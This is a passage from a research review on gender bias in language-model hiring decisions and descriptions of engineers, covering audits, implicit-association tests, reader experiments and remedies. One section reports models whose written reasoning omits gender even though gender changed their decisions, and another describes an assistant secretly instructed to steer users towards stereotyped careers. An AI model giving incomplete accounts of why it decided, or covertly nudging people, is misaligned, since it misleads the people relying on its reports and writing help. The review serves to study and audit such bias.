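The p-values are probably too small, because the analysis did not account for differences between individual names and the models assigned whole classes at once. But a few unusual names are unlikely to explain the result, since there were 70 names per gender and the result was in the same direction for all three models.

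### Why the results conflict

The team assignments also offer the best test of whether more information reduces the effect of a name, because Entezami and colleagues varied the information but used the same models. The table shows men's odds of being assigned to interface design rather than core development, divided by women's odds. A value of 1 means no difference.

| What the model knew | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
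|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.12 | below 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Name and year of study | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Name and skills that suit both teams | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.70 |

The effect of gender shrank when the models had more information about the students, but it did not disappear. The rows are not perfectly comparable because the last one includes only students who suited both teams. Still, the pattern fits the contrast between letters written from a bare prompt and summaries of a complete résumé. It also suggests that a gap is most likely where the facts do not determine the model's output. Averages over a whole text could hide such a gap because most sentences repeat the record.

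The information given to the models cannot explain everything, since Wan and colleagues found a gap in letters based on fixed biographies. The gap may be smaller in résumé summaries because they mainly repeat the facts, while recommendation letters call for praise and anecdotes that go beyond them. The gender signal may also matter, because the biographies contained gendered words throughout, whereas the summary studies relied mostly on names. Nghiem and colleagues also told their models to write neutrally and add nothing unsupported. The models had changed by the time of the summary studies, but with so many other differences, the smaller gap cannot be attributed to better models alone.

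An auditor could separate these explanations by having one current model write both a letter and a short summary about each engineer, with and without an instruction to avoid "he" and "she". If the gap appears only in the letters, it is due to the type of text. If it appears only when the model may use gendered pronouns, the instruction had suppressed it.

Some of the conflict may also come from differences in what the researchers measured. Seshadri and colleagues measured tone and readability, Kaplan and colleagues counted types of words, and Leininger and colleagues tested whether gender could be guessed. The same texts could pass the first test, give mixed results on the second and fail the third.

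### Which models the evidence covers

| Study | Output | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, 2023 | Letters | ChatGPT, Alpaca |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2024 | Letters | ChatGPT |
| Wan and Chang, 2024 | Biographies, reviews and letters | GPT-3.5 and others |
| Seshadri and colleagues, 2025 | Résumé summaries | GPT-4o, Command-R, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B |
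| Bano and colleagues, 2025 | Recommendations and selections | GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot |
| Nghiem and colleagues, 2026 | Résumé summaries | GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 32B |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2026 | Workplace texts in character | GPT-5 nano, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 1B, DeepSeek-R1, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon-Mamba 7B |
| Leininger and colleagues, 2026 | German résumés | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3 (4B, 8B and 14B) |
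| Entezami and colleagues, 2026 | Team assignments | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 |

All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which were in use by the autumn of 2026. The summary studies, which had the most reassuring results, used no models newer than the GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 generation. Many of the models are also small and cheap, so the results are less informative about the leading chatbots, but they may still apply to companies that want to process thousands of résumés cheaply.

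Newer or larger models do not necessarily show weaker gender patterns. GPT-5.2 showed a stronger pattern than the older GPT-4.1 in all three rows of the team-assignment table, though the difference was slight when the models were given the students' skills. In the German study, the program guessed gender correctly from 64 per cent of the résumés from the smallest Qwen model and 69 per cent of those from the largest.

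## Whether comparing skills finds bias that overt statements hide

The quickest way to look for gender bias in a model is to ask it directly. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the research, gives the example of asking "Are men better at leadership?", to which a model might respond by rejecting the premise and cautioning against bias. Comparing how the model describes Peter's and Helen's skills takes thousands of texts and a codebook, so it is worth doing only if it finds bias that the direct question misses.

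### Statements, choices and descriptions

An auditor can examine the same model's overt statements, choices and descriptions. Overt statements are its answers to direct questions about gender and ability, such as whether women make good mechanical engineers. Choices are the decisions that a decision audit records, such as whether the model would interview Peter or Helen. Descriptions are the text it writes about either candidate.

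Training could correct the first level and leave the third unchanged. Developers commonly train models with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. A rater can easily reject an answer that says women are worse engineers. But when an answer says that Helen trains graduates and helped to cut a pump's vibration, the rater sees an accurate, friendly paragraph. Any problem becomes visible only when it is compared with Peter's paragraph, which the rater never sees. Filtering the training text has the same weakness, because a filter that removes a page of insults would still keep a thousand kind profiles that each mention a woman's patience first.

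A model's choices between candidates show bias less openly than overt statements do, but more openly than its descriptions of their skills. A single decision to interview Peter doesn't prove bias, but choices are easy to count, and some employers have to count them. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Developers therefore have more reason to even out a model's choices than its wording.

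### Judging a dialect

The best-known evidence that language models can have biases their overt statements hide concerns race. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched-guise technique of sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. Their version, matched-guise probing, replaces the listeners with a language model. They put 2,019 tweets in African American English, and a standard American English translation of each, into prompts that never mention race, such as "A person who says … tends to be". They then measured the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. If "lazy" is more probable after the African American English version than after the standard one, the model associates the word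 with the dialect.

When the researchers named African Americans in the prompt to measure overt stereotypes, GPT-4's top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of the dialect, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models also convicted more often when the text was in the dialect (68.7 per cent) than when it was in standard English (62.1 per cent).

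A comparison of two older models supports the explanation about training. GPT-3.5 was trained with human feedback, and its predecessor, GPT-3, was not. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the overt adjectives averaged −0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for GPT-3.5. The adjectives for the dialect hardly differed, at −1.15 and −1.03. The two models differ in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole change, but one would expect this pattern if raters corrected only the bias they could see.

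It is less clear that the result applies to engineers' names. The prompt in the dialect study conceals which group the person belongs to, whereas "Helen" in a description audit signals a woman almost as plainly as the word "woman" does, and only the outcome is subtle.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this difference matters. It compares Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Alignment cut the model's agreement with statements linking "black" to negative things from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. But when the model had to pair the words "black" and "white" with good and bad things, alignment raised the share of stereotyped pairings from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent (an even split would be 50 per cent). When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the aligned model's share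 was 38.5 per cent. Sun and colleagues think that the aligned model interprets "black" and "white" on their own as colours, so its training against racist output has no effect. If so, that kind of training is more likely to affect a text about Helen, because her name leaves little doubt about her gender.

Naming a group doesn't always reduce bias, either. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared prompts that name a dialect with prompts that use it. Naming the dialect produced stronger negative associations, according to a summary in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026). Developers have probably made much less effort to prevent prejudice about German dialects than about race, which would explain the contrast.

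### Pairing words with "boy" and "girl"

For gender, the main evidence comes from word associations. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Their version asks a model to write one of two labels beside each word in a list. For school subjects, the score is:

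bias = share of "girl" labels on humanities + share of "boy" labels on sciences − 1

In a typical response, GPT-4 wrote "boy" beside five of the seven sciences, including engineering, and "girl" beside five of the seven humanities. This gives an association score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, where 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one. All eight models in the study linked science with boys. Yet GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with blatant statements such as "women are bad at managing people". When it had to assign two workshops to a married couple, Ben and Julia, it still tended to give Ben the management workshop and Julia the wedding one.

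*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports a similar gap in seven models, which showed no bias when asked directly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender". *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), which compares questions that name a group with questions that only hint at it, suggests that such gaps occur when the context leaves the answer open. In those cases, all eight open-weight models in the comparison showed more bias with the hints. When the context settled the answer, bias was near zero even with hints. In the audits of letters and team assignments, the gap was also largest where the facts least constrained the response.

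Word associations are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because matching a list of sciences and humanities to two labels resembles a puzzle whose obvious solution is the stereotype. Oldenhof and colleagues gave a test of this type to 40 Dutch speakers. For each word of standard Dutch or Straattaal, a multiethnic street variety, participants chose between a name that suggested a migration background and one that did not. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, every answer followed the stereotype. The researchers suspect that people noticed the pattern and applied it deliberately. A model's score may likewise reflect knowledge of a stereotype rather than a tendency to apply it to a particular engineer. Bai and colleagues do not consider a score of zero always desirable, since a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

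The score also depends on whether the model reasons step by step before answering. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the test on 15 stereotypes with and without this reasoning.

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
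| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two different models, but the Claude row changes only the reasoning setting. Across all the models, the link between men's names and careers was one of the two that weakened most with reasoning. Reasoning did not weaken the associations of non-social words, such as the link between "cause" and negative words, so it seems to affect social stereotypes in particular. A description audit should therefore use the reasoning setting that ordinary users get, because results without reasoning may exaggerate the bias in what those users read.

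### More women in stories, in the same order

Stories are closer to descriptions, since the model writes freely. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to open a story about a character in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation, and inferred each character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80 per cent of the characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. GPT-2 XL, an older model from before intensive alignment, gave 82 per cent of its stories a male protagonist, so Chen and colleagues suspect that alignment increased the number of women.

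But the order of the occupations, from most male to most female, still resembled human stereotypes. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of occupation pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For GPT-4o, tau was 0.57 against people's ratings of how masculine each job seems, so roughly 78 per cent of pairs were in the same order. A model can thus add women to every occupation and still have more women among nurses than among engineers.

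Chen and colleagues also conclude that the stories match stereotypes better than they match the real workforce, but the evidence for this is weaker. For GPT-4o, tau against labour statistics was 0.54, which means about 77 per cent of occupation pairs were in the same order in both rankings. The statistics also group some occupations that the ratings keep separate, such as writers and authors, which makes the real ranking harder to match. The finding that the order resembles stereotypes does not depend on this comparison.

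Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, asked models who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, then had the same models write scripts and other media about someone doing each one. The direct answers agreed well with a survey of 695 people. On average across five general-purpose models, men's share of the roles was 44 per cent in the direct answers and 66 per cent in the generated media. For cooks, the share rose from 16 to 79 per cent.

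The result confirms that direct questions can fail to predict free writing, but the shift is towards men, whereas Chen and colleagues found a surplus of women. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in roles, countries, languages and how each team identified a character's gender. Outside the United States, the shift was small and not significant in English, but much larger in Hindi and Yoruba. Their direct question asked who does a job, not who is good at it. Both studies measure which gender appears in a role, so neither result would change if a story featured a woman engineer but gave most of the technical work to her male colleague.

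### Factors missing from a model's reasons

Asking a model to explain each decision and checking whether gender comes up is an unreliable way to find bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The researchers change one factor in a résumé, such as the applicant's gender, and count the cases where the decision changes. Suppose that out of 1,000 résumés, 50 get an interview only in the woman's version and 20 only in the man's, while the other 930 get the same decision both times. The effect is (50 − 20) ÷ 1,000, or 3 percentage points in the woman's favour. The researchers call the effect unverbalised if the model's reasoning cites gender as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

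In their hiring task, seven models screened applicants for a software engineering job. Five had an unverbalised gender effect, which favoured women by 2.8 to 5.1 points. Across the hiring, loan and university tasks, 22 such effects favoured women and none favoured men. Karvonen and Marks had already found that Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning about the same set of résumés did not mention gender.

Arcuschin and colleagues showed that gender can influence a model's decision about a software engineer without appearing in its explanation. The bias they found favoured women, so an unstated bias need not follow the traditional pattern of favouring men. A missing reason does not show that a model is concealing anything, and they do not claim that it does. They treat the written reasoning as one more output, which may or may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Some models did mention demographics,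 and Grok 4.1 Fast did so often.

### Decision audits that disagree

Many other decision audits have also found a preference for women. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so differences between the CVs cancelled out. Every model chose women more often. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) extended the test to favourable outcomes, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and unfavourable ones, such as a layoff. The preference for women almost disappeared for unfavourable outcomes, so the models were not simply picking the woman's name regardless of the decision.

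In a Japanese setting, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models, taken together, scored identical résumés higher under women's names, though the gap was not significant for Llama 3.3 70B. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026), which is closer to engineering, found that models reviewing human-written code approved women's submissions more often than men's, although the code was about equally correct. This comparison is less controlled than one that presents the same code under two names.

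Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, found the opposite in most of the models they tested. They showed mid-sized open models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal and asked which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", should get an interview.

| Audit | What the model judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rozado, CVs in pairs | Two full CVs | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
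| Rozado, CVs alone | One CV, scored from 1 to 10 | Women ahead by d = 0.09 |
| Rozado, favourable outcomes | Two people's documents | Women chosen 56.4% of the time |
| Rozado, unfavourable outcomes | Two people's documents | Women chosen 48.7% of the time |
| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | Matched résumés | Women scored 0.16 points higher |
| *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* | Code | 70.6% of women's and 62.9% of men's approved |
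| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | A job advertisement and two titles | Women chosen 1.4% to 87.3% of the time, depending on the model |

The amount of information the models were given probably explains much of the conflict. Rozado's models had two careers to compare, whereas "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" differ only in gender. Model size is a less convincing explanation, because Rozado's 22 models included some small ones, which also favoured women. An explicit gender label can't explain a preference for men either, because the share of women chosen rose to 58.9 per cent when Rozado added one to the CVs. The very wide range in the last row, among models of similar size, suggests that different models break ties in different ways.

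Critics can reasonably argue that forcing a model to choose between two people creates a difference. When the models Rozado tested scored each CV alone, women scored only negligibly higher, and no single model's result was significant after correction. Bai and colleagues found GPT-4 less biased when it judged one person at a time instead of comparing two. The order of the CVs also influenced the choice in Rozado's test, where the models chose the first CV 63.5 per cent of the time, a larger effect than that of gender.

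Still, forcing a choice can't by itself explain the direction of a model's preference. A model with no preference would split evenly once the auditor had balanced the order. Employers also choose between finalists, so the paired test resembles one real use. An audit should report both formats because they measure different things. A description audit doesn't force a choice between people, although its word limit forces a similar choice between skills.

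### Favoured in the choice, different in the description

A model that prefers women in hiring may still describe their skills differently from men's. Its choice depends on the total credit each candidate receives, while its descriptions show what the credit is for. Suppose a model's outputs imply 7 points for Peter's technical skill and 5 for his work with people, and 5 and 7 for Helen. If women also get a half-point bonus, Helen's total is 12.5 to Peter's 12, so the model will choose her. Its description of her may still begin with training graduates rather than her technical skill.

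Existing audits show versions of this pattern. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, models were more likely to hire women than men and rated women as more qualified, but recommended paying them less. Some models recommended about 89 cents for each dollar paid to a man. The models Rozado tested favoured women in every profession, but tended to favour them more in professions that employ more women (r = 0.48).

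The most balanced model in the Indian study, Llama 3.1 8B, chose women 41 per cent of the time. But it was less likely to choose a woman when the advertisement mentioned coding or hardware, and more likely when it mentioned writing or career counselling. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's threshold so that the model chose women for half of the jobs. Even then, between 21 and 38 per cent of the women would have had to change occupations for their distribution to match the men's.

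GPT-4.1 is the nearest example in engineering. In the hiring task by Arcuschin and colleagues, it favoured women for a software engineering interview by about 3 points. In the classroom experiment by Entezami and colleagues, it put men in core development more often than equally suited women. A company that used it for both tasks might interview slightly more women and then assign them to the core team less often than equally suited men. But these were separate experiments, and both measured choices. Whether GPT-4.1 would also describe a woman's code differently has not been tested.

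### Belief, prediction and selective reporting

Calling a bias "hidden" suggests that the model holds one opinion and voices another. Psychologists can at least ask whether a person's quick reactions and considered answers come from different mental processes. Oldenhof and colleagues doubt that the distinction applies to models, whose answers all come from the same learned parameters. In their study, models' scores on the word test correlated fairly closely with their direct ratings (0.58), while people's reaction-time scores hardly correlated with theirs (0.19). But the ratings were about who uses Straattaal, a topic that developers have little reason to train models to avoid, so the result does not show that models' statements and associations would agree about women's ability.

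Kazemi and colleagues use "explicit" and "implicit" only as labels for two kinds of task. An auditor can do the same, because the claim about engineers does not require the model to have a hidden belief. By counting outputs, the auditor can settle whether changing the name changes the description when it does not change the answer to a direct question.

Another objection is that indirect tests may not predict what a model does in use. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three short tests of gender and occupation with three realistic writing tasks, including bedtime stories, on seven models. The least biased model on the short tests was also the least biased on the writing tasks no more often than chance would predict. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Bai and colleagues did find a relationship in GPT-4, where the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68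 times as high for each one-point rise in the association score. But they ran both tasks in the same prompt, so GPT-4 may simply have made decisions consistent with the list it had just written.

This objection is serious for word lists but much less so for descriptions. People use staff biographies, so an auditor who examines them is measuring the output itself rather than a proxy. Still, a gap in biographies does not necessarily predict a gap in interviews or pay.

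Selective reporting is harder to dismiss, because a direct question gives one result and a comparison of skills can give dozens. The comparison will almost always seem to find more bias unless the auditor has named one primary outcome in advance. Auditors who want to explore can follow Arcuschin and colleagues, who used 30 inputs to generate possible factors, tested each factor on hundreds or thousands of inputs, and applied the Bonferroni correction.

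### A result that would show added information

Comparing skills is worthwhile if it finds a stable difference in a model whose overt statements and choices show none. The auditor has to test the statements, choices and descriptions on the same version of the model, using the same engineer profiles and names for the choices and the descriptions.

| Overt statements | Choices | Descriptions | What the comparison of skills adds |
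|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Stable difference | A bias that both cheaper tests missed |
| Even | Favour one gender | Stable difference | Detail about a model that the choices had already flagged |
| Uneven | Even or uneven | Stable difference | Detail about a model that the direct question had already flagged |
| Even | Even | Even | Reassurance, but no new bias |

A result counts as "even" only if the model passes an equivalence test; a non-significant result is not enough. For the direct questions, the auditor can apply this test to the model's agreement with matched statements about men's and women's engineering ability. The difference in descriptions is "stable" if it recurs with new names, new profiles and reworded prompts.

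No published study appears to have shown that comparing skills finds bias against engineers that overt statements hide. The work on dialect and word associations makes it plausible that a model could pass the first test and fail the third, but it does not measure descriptions of skills. The nearest direct evidence, from the résumé summaries studied by Nghiem and colleagues, gives little reason to expect a large gap, because the types of task that the models selected hardly varied with the name. But those summaries covered many occupations, and the models were told to write neutrally. The summaries also do not show whether a model hedges a woman's engineering achievement more often, or credits more of it to her colleagues.

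## Whether the wording affects readers and what reduces the difference

A stable difference between the descriptions of Peter and Helen does little harm if readers judge the two engineers alike. A hiring manager, for example, might ignore the phrasing and look only for the 30 per cent fall in vibration. To test whether the wording affects readers, an auditor has to run a second experiment in which people judge the engineers from the model's descriptions.

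### Crossing the text with the name

In this second-stage test, each reader sees one description, rates the engineer's competence, likeability and hireability, and suggests a salary. The auditor can separate the effect of the wording from the reader's response to the name by showing each text under both names. Half the readers of Peter's text see it with "Peter" and "he", and the other half see it with "Helen" and "she". Helen's text is split the same way. These invented averages, on a scale from 1 to 7, illustrate possible results.

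| Text | Name shown | Competence | Likeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for Peter | Peter | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Written for Peter | Helen | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Written for Helen | Peter | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Written for Helen | Helen | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Readers rated Peter's description 0.5 points higher for competence than Helen's under either name, and they rated either description 0.2 points higher under the name Peter. Together, these differences account for the 0.7-point gap between Peter's description under his name (5.6) and Helen's under hers (4.9).

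For likeability, however, the effect of the wording depends on whose name is on it. Compared with Helen's text, Peter's text lowers the rating by 0.2 points under Peter's name and by 0.9 points under Helen's. The 0.7-point difference is an interaction between wording and name. A third version with the name masked gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of the wording alone, but it can't reveal an interaction.

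The auditor should draw the texts at random from the audit, because choosing the most striking pairs would exaggerate the effect. The study needs many texts for the same reason it needs many names. Detecting an effect of d = 0.2 takes nearly 800 readers, and the same readers can be used to test both the effect of the wording and the effect of the name. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many readers, which is more than 3,000, because an interaction is a difference between two differences.

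### What gendered letters do to their readers

Nobody appears to have tested whether the wording of descriptions of engineers affects the people who read them. Nghiem and colleagues' hiring simulation used models as the readers, so the best evidence about people comes from recommendation letters. In *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, Madera, Hebl and colleagues (2018) studied 624 real letters for 174 applicants for assistant professorships. They counted "doubt raisers", which are phrases that make a reader question whether the applicant suits the job. These include open criticism, hedges, irrelevant remarks and faint praise such as "needs only minimum supervision". Both male and female writers used more doubt raisers in letters for women.

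In a second study, 305 professors evaluated letters, and certain kinds of doubt raiser hurt men and women alike (in the table's terms, an effect of the text without an interaction). *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of the obstacles facing women faculty of color, reports that one sentence raising doubt in an otherwise positive letter was enough to lower ratings of competence. A model that wrote "helped to cut" for Helen might therefore lower her ratings. But that phrase is milder than the review's example, "She is unlikely to become a superstar", and readers may not notice it.

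Communal wording may also affect readers. *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, an earlier paper by Madera, Michelle Hebl and Randi Martin, found that applicants whose letters described them in more communal terms did worse in hiring decisions.

Economists have gone further and separated the letter from the reader's response to the candidate's gender. Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, started from almost 9,000 real letters for about 2,900 economists seeking their first academic job. Women were 3.6 percentage points less likely than men to get a letter stressing ability and 2.3 points more likely to get one stressing hard work. The researchers then ran experiments with over 1,000 academic economists and over 1,100 people recruited online. Some participants acted as referees and chose an ability letter, a hard-work letter or a neutral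 one for a candidate. Others acted as recruiters. The researchers split the resulting gender gap in hiring into two parts:

total gap = direct part (same letter, different gender) + systemic part (different letters)

Recruiters preferred women to men with the same letter, but the letters referees chose for women reduced this advantage. When the referees held stereotyped or uninformed views about gender, the advantage became a disadvantage of about 5 per cent. Most referees picked the letter they thought would work best, but they underestimated how much an ability letter would help a woman.

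The same thing could happen to Helen. If a recruiter slightly prefers women and Helen's description slightly undersells her, she and Peter may get equal ratings, and an auditor who never swapped the names would conclude that the wording was harmless.

### Jennifer, John and the writing assistant

Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, changed the wording earlier, while evaluators were still writing. They recruited 672 people in the United States, who read equally strong résumés from Jennifer and John, two recent graduates applying for a job as a financial analyst. Participants then wrote about 150 words on each candidate from memory, using an autocomplete tool based on GPT-4o. For Jennifer, the tool offered one group phrases about competence, such as "confident in financial analysis", a second group phrases about warmth, and a third group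 neutral phrases. The phrases for John were always neutral. Participants then judged both candidates with their own evaluations in front of them.

| Outcome (about 222 people per group) | Neutral phrases | Warmth phrases | Competence phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would hire Jennifer | 41.5% | 39.7% | 44.6% |
| Would enjoy working with Jennifer more | 149 people | 158 people | 126 people |
| Average salary for Jennifer | $64,132 | $64,174 | $64,446 |
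| Average salary for John | $65,116 | $64,845 | $64,802 |
| John's lead | $984 | $671 | $356 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the competence phrases made Jennifer seem more competent and eliminated the pay gap, but also made her less likeable. The evidence for the first two effects is weak. Compared with the neutral group, ratings of her technical skill rose by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, which could be due to chance (p = 0.093), and no other competence rating changed reliably. More people in the competence group than in the warmth group trusted Jennifer to lead a difficult project (98 against 75), but the competence group did not differ reliably from the neutral group. The hiring choice did not change significantly either.

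The claim about pay rests on John's lead being statistically significant in two groups but not in the third, which doesn't test whether the lead shrank. The published figures imply that it shrank by $628 between the neutral and competence groups, with a standard error of about $450, so chance could easily explain the change. Half of the change came from lower offers to John, although his phrases were the same in both groups. A University of Chicago article about the experiment repeats the claim that the phrases "eliminated the salary gap", which these numbers don't support.

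The drop in likeability is clearer. Fewer people than in the neutral group expected to enjoy working with Jennifer (p = 0.038), and her ratings fell by 0.39 points for warmth and 0.30 for friendliness.

### Backlash

Liu and colleagues suspect backlash, the social penalty for breaking a rule about how one's gender should behave. Stereotypes about women can be descriptive (beliefs about what women are like, such as warm) or prescriptive (beliefs about what they ought to be like). A woman who comes across as forceful contradicts both, and because people feel she should have been warmer, they like her less than they would like an equally forceful man. Alice Eagly and Steven Karau add in their role congruity theory (2002) that a woman who seems warm may look unsuited to a job that people associate with toughness. One participant in the neutral group rejected Jennifer as "too kind for this type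 of industry". In Warden's thesis on engineering résumés, the woman with masculine pastimes was the least liked of the four applicants, as one would expect from backlash.

Yet the Jennifer experiment can't establish that backlash caused her drop in likeability. The tool matched its phrases to the tone of the participant's sentence, so it also offered criticisms. In the competence group these included "takes charge too much" and "less approachable in group settings", which would make anybody seem less pleasant. John never received such phrases, so nobody knows whether his likeability would have dropped as much. Liu and colleagues describe the pattern only as consistent with backlash. An auditor can test for backlash with the crossed design, where it would appear as the interaction in the likeability column.

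The people who judged Jennifer had also written about her. Psychologists have found that arguing for a view can lead people to believe it, so writing "confident" may have influenced participants more than reading it would. People who read an engineer's staff biography usually had no part in writing it, so its wording may affect them less.

### When the assistant's bias reaches the writer

People often build on a model's suggestions instead of copying them, so a difference in the model's wording could end up in text that a person signs. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 123 university students. Each student read a short biography of an undergraduate and wrote a career plan for them. Each of the four biographies had a male and a female version that differed only in the name and pronouns. Some students worked alone. Others used Llama 3.3 70B,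 which the researchers had secretly instructed either to rely only on the person's experience and skills or to steer men and women towards stereotypical careers. The researchers then used Wan and Chang's classifier to measure the share of agentic sentences in each plan.

| Assistant | Essays about men | Essays about women | Gap (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 |
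| Neutral instructions | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 |
| Biased instructions | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 |

When students used the biased assistant, their essays about women became less agentic, while their essays about men hardly changed. They also recommended a job that matched the gender stereotype in 71 per cent of essays, compared with 45 per cent for students working alone. None of the 42 students who used the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual.

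The groups were small, and the comparison with unaided writing is less certain than the one with the neutral assistant. The gap was 0.125 larger with the biased assistant than with no assistant, but the published figures imply a 95 per cent interval from about −0.02 to 0.27. The finding for women's essays alone is firmer, since their agency was significantly lower with the biased assistant than in either of the other groups.

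The experiment shows that a strong bias in an assistant can carry over into what people write. It doesn't measure how biased ordinary assistants are or what effect they would have, because the researchers introduced the bias and no group used the model without special instructions. When Llama wrote the essays itself, its gap was 0.343 under the biased instructions and 0.019 under the neutral ones. If an ordinary model's gap is close to 0.019, it has little bias to pass on.

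In an earlier experiment, from 2023, Thiemo Wambsganss and colleagues studied students who wrote peer reviews in German with a model's help and found no gender bias in the students' texts. Hossain and colleagues point out that the model's suggestions had shown no measurable bias either, which is probably why none transferred to the students' writing.

Writers also have their own habits. Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, had 414 people continue short stories on a simulated phone keyboard. Some got no suggestions, while others got single-word suggestions from Llama 2 that followed or contradicted stereotypes, for example by making a president a man or a woman. Without suggestions, stories with a male president outnumbered those with a female one by 14.7 to 1. When the keyboard always suggested a woman, the ratio was still 2.4 to 1. In the detective story, people were also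 less likely to accept a word that would make the character a woman.

Stereotypical suggestions, by contrast, did not significantly change the stories. This seems to contradict Hossain and colleagues, but the unaided stories were already so stereotyped that they could hardly become more so, and a single suggested word gives less direction than a conversation with a chatbot. Women made up 26.3 per cent of American detectives in 2023. Baumler and Daumé estimate that the keyboard would have to suggest a woman 52.2 per cent of the time for the stories to match that share, so correcting the model is not enough to remove the stereotype from what people write with it.

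### Retesting a remedy

Anyone trying to reduce a gap should treat each remedy as a new system and repeat the audit on it, using names and profiles that weren't used to design the remedy. They should measure the change in the gap, with its own uncertainty interval, because a gap that was significant before the remedy and isn't afterwards may have barely changed, as with Jennifer's salary.

The auditor should also compare the descriptions with the no-name baseline, because a remedy can close the gap by making the men's descriptions less technical. Hossain and colleagues' neutral assistant had a similar effect. Compared with unaided writing, it lowered the agency of essays about men by 0.074 and raised that of essays about women by only 0.012. Counting missing facts and unsupported claims will show whether a remedy has made the descriptions worse in other ways.

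### Removing the name before generation

The most direct remedy is to send the model the profile without a name, have it write about "the engineer", and add the name and pronouns afterwards. The name then can't affect the model's wording. A simple program should add them, because a second model given the name might also rewrite the surrounding sentences.

In the German study, Leininger and colleagues removed the names only after models had written the résumés, when the wording already revealed gender. Leaving the names out of the prompts would have removed the source of that signal, and they advise applicants who use a model to leave their names out.

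Gender clues are harder to remove from real profiles, because deleting the name of a women's engineering society may also delete the evidence that the engineer chaired it. An ordinary name-swap audit can't test name masking, because without the names both versions of the input are identical and any difference between the outputs is noise. The auditor has to vary the remaining clues instead, for example by exchanging a netball team for a rugby team. If a model or recruiter favours women over men with equal records, masking names can remove that preference as well as any bias against women.

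### Instructing the model to be neutral

Adding an instruction, such as "use only the facts in the profile and ignore gender," is easier and leaves the name in place. The small gap in Llama's essays under neutral instructions is encouraging, but without a version that had no instructions, we can't tell how much the prompt's wording contributed. However, Karvonen and Marks found that an instruction not to discriminate did not prevent gaps in realistic hiring prompts. Mentioning gender may also make the model treat the request as a bias test.

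A model given such an instruction can treat men and women equally and still favour one kind of job for both. Llama's neutral essays recommended jobs held mostly by men to 67.5 per cent of both the men and the women. Those jobs may not suit a person whose strengths lie elsewhere.

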